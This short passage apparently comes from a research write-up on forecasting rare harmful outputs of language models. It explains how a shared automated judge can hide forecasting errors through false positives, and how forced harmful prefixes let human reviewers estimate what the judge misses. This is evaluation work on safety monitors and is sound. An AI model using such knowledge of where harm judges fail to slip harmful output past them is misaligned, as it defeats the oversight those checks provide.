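Comparing forecasts with production results does not expose these errors, because Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If the grader wrongly flags 3 harmless responses out of 100,000 both times, a forecast of 4 per 100,000 will match the measured rate even though the true rate is about 1.

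Checking the outputs that the judge flagged also doesn't reveal the harms it missed. To find those, people have to read some of the outputs that the judge passed, and forced prefixes make this easier because they make harm more common. If a fifth of the test outputs are harmful, a few hundred human labels give a reasonable estimate of s, while the same number of unforced outputs would probably contain no harm. The estimate applies only to harm that follows the forced prefixes, and the judge may be worse at recognising an accidental slip than a plan that the model has spelled out.
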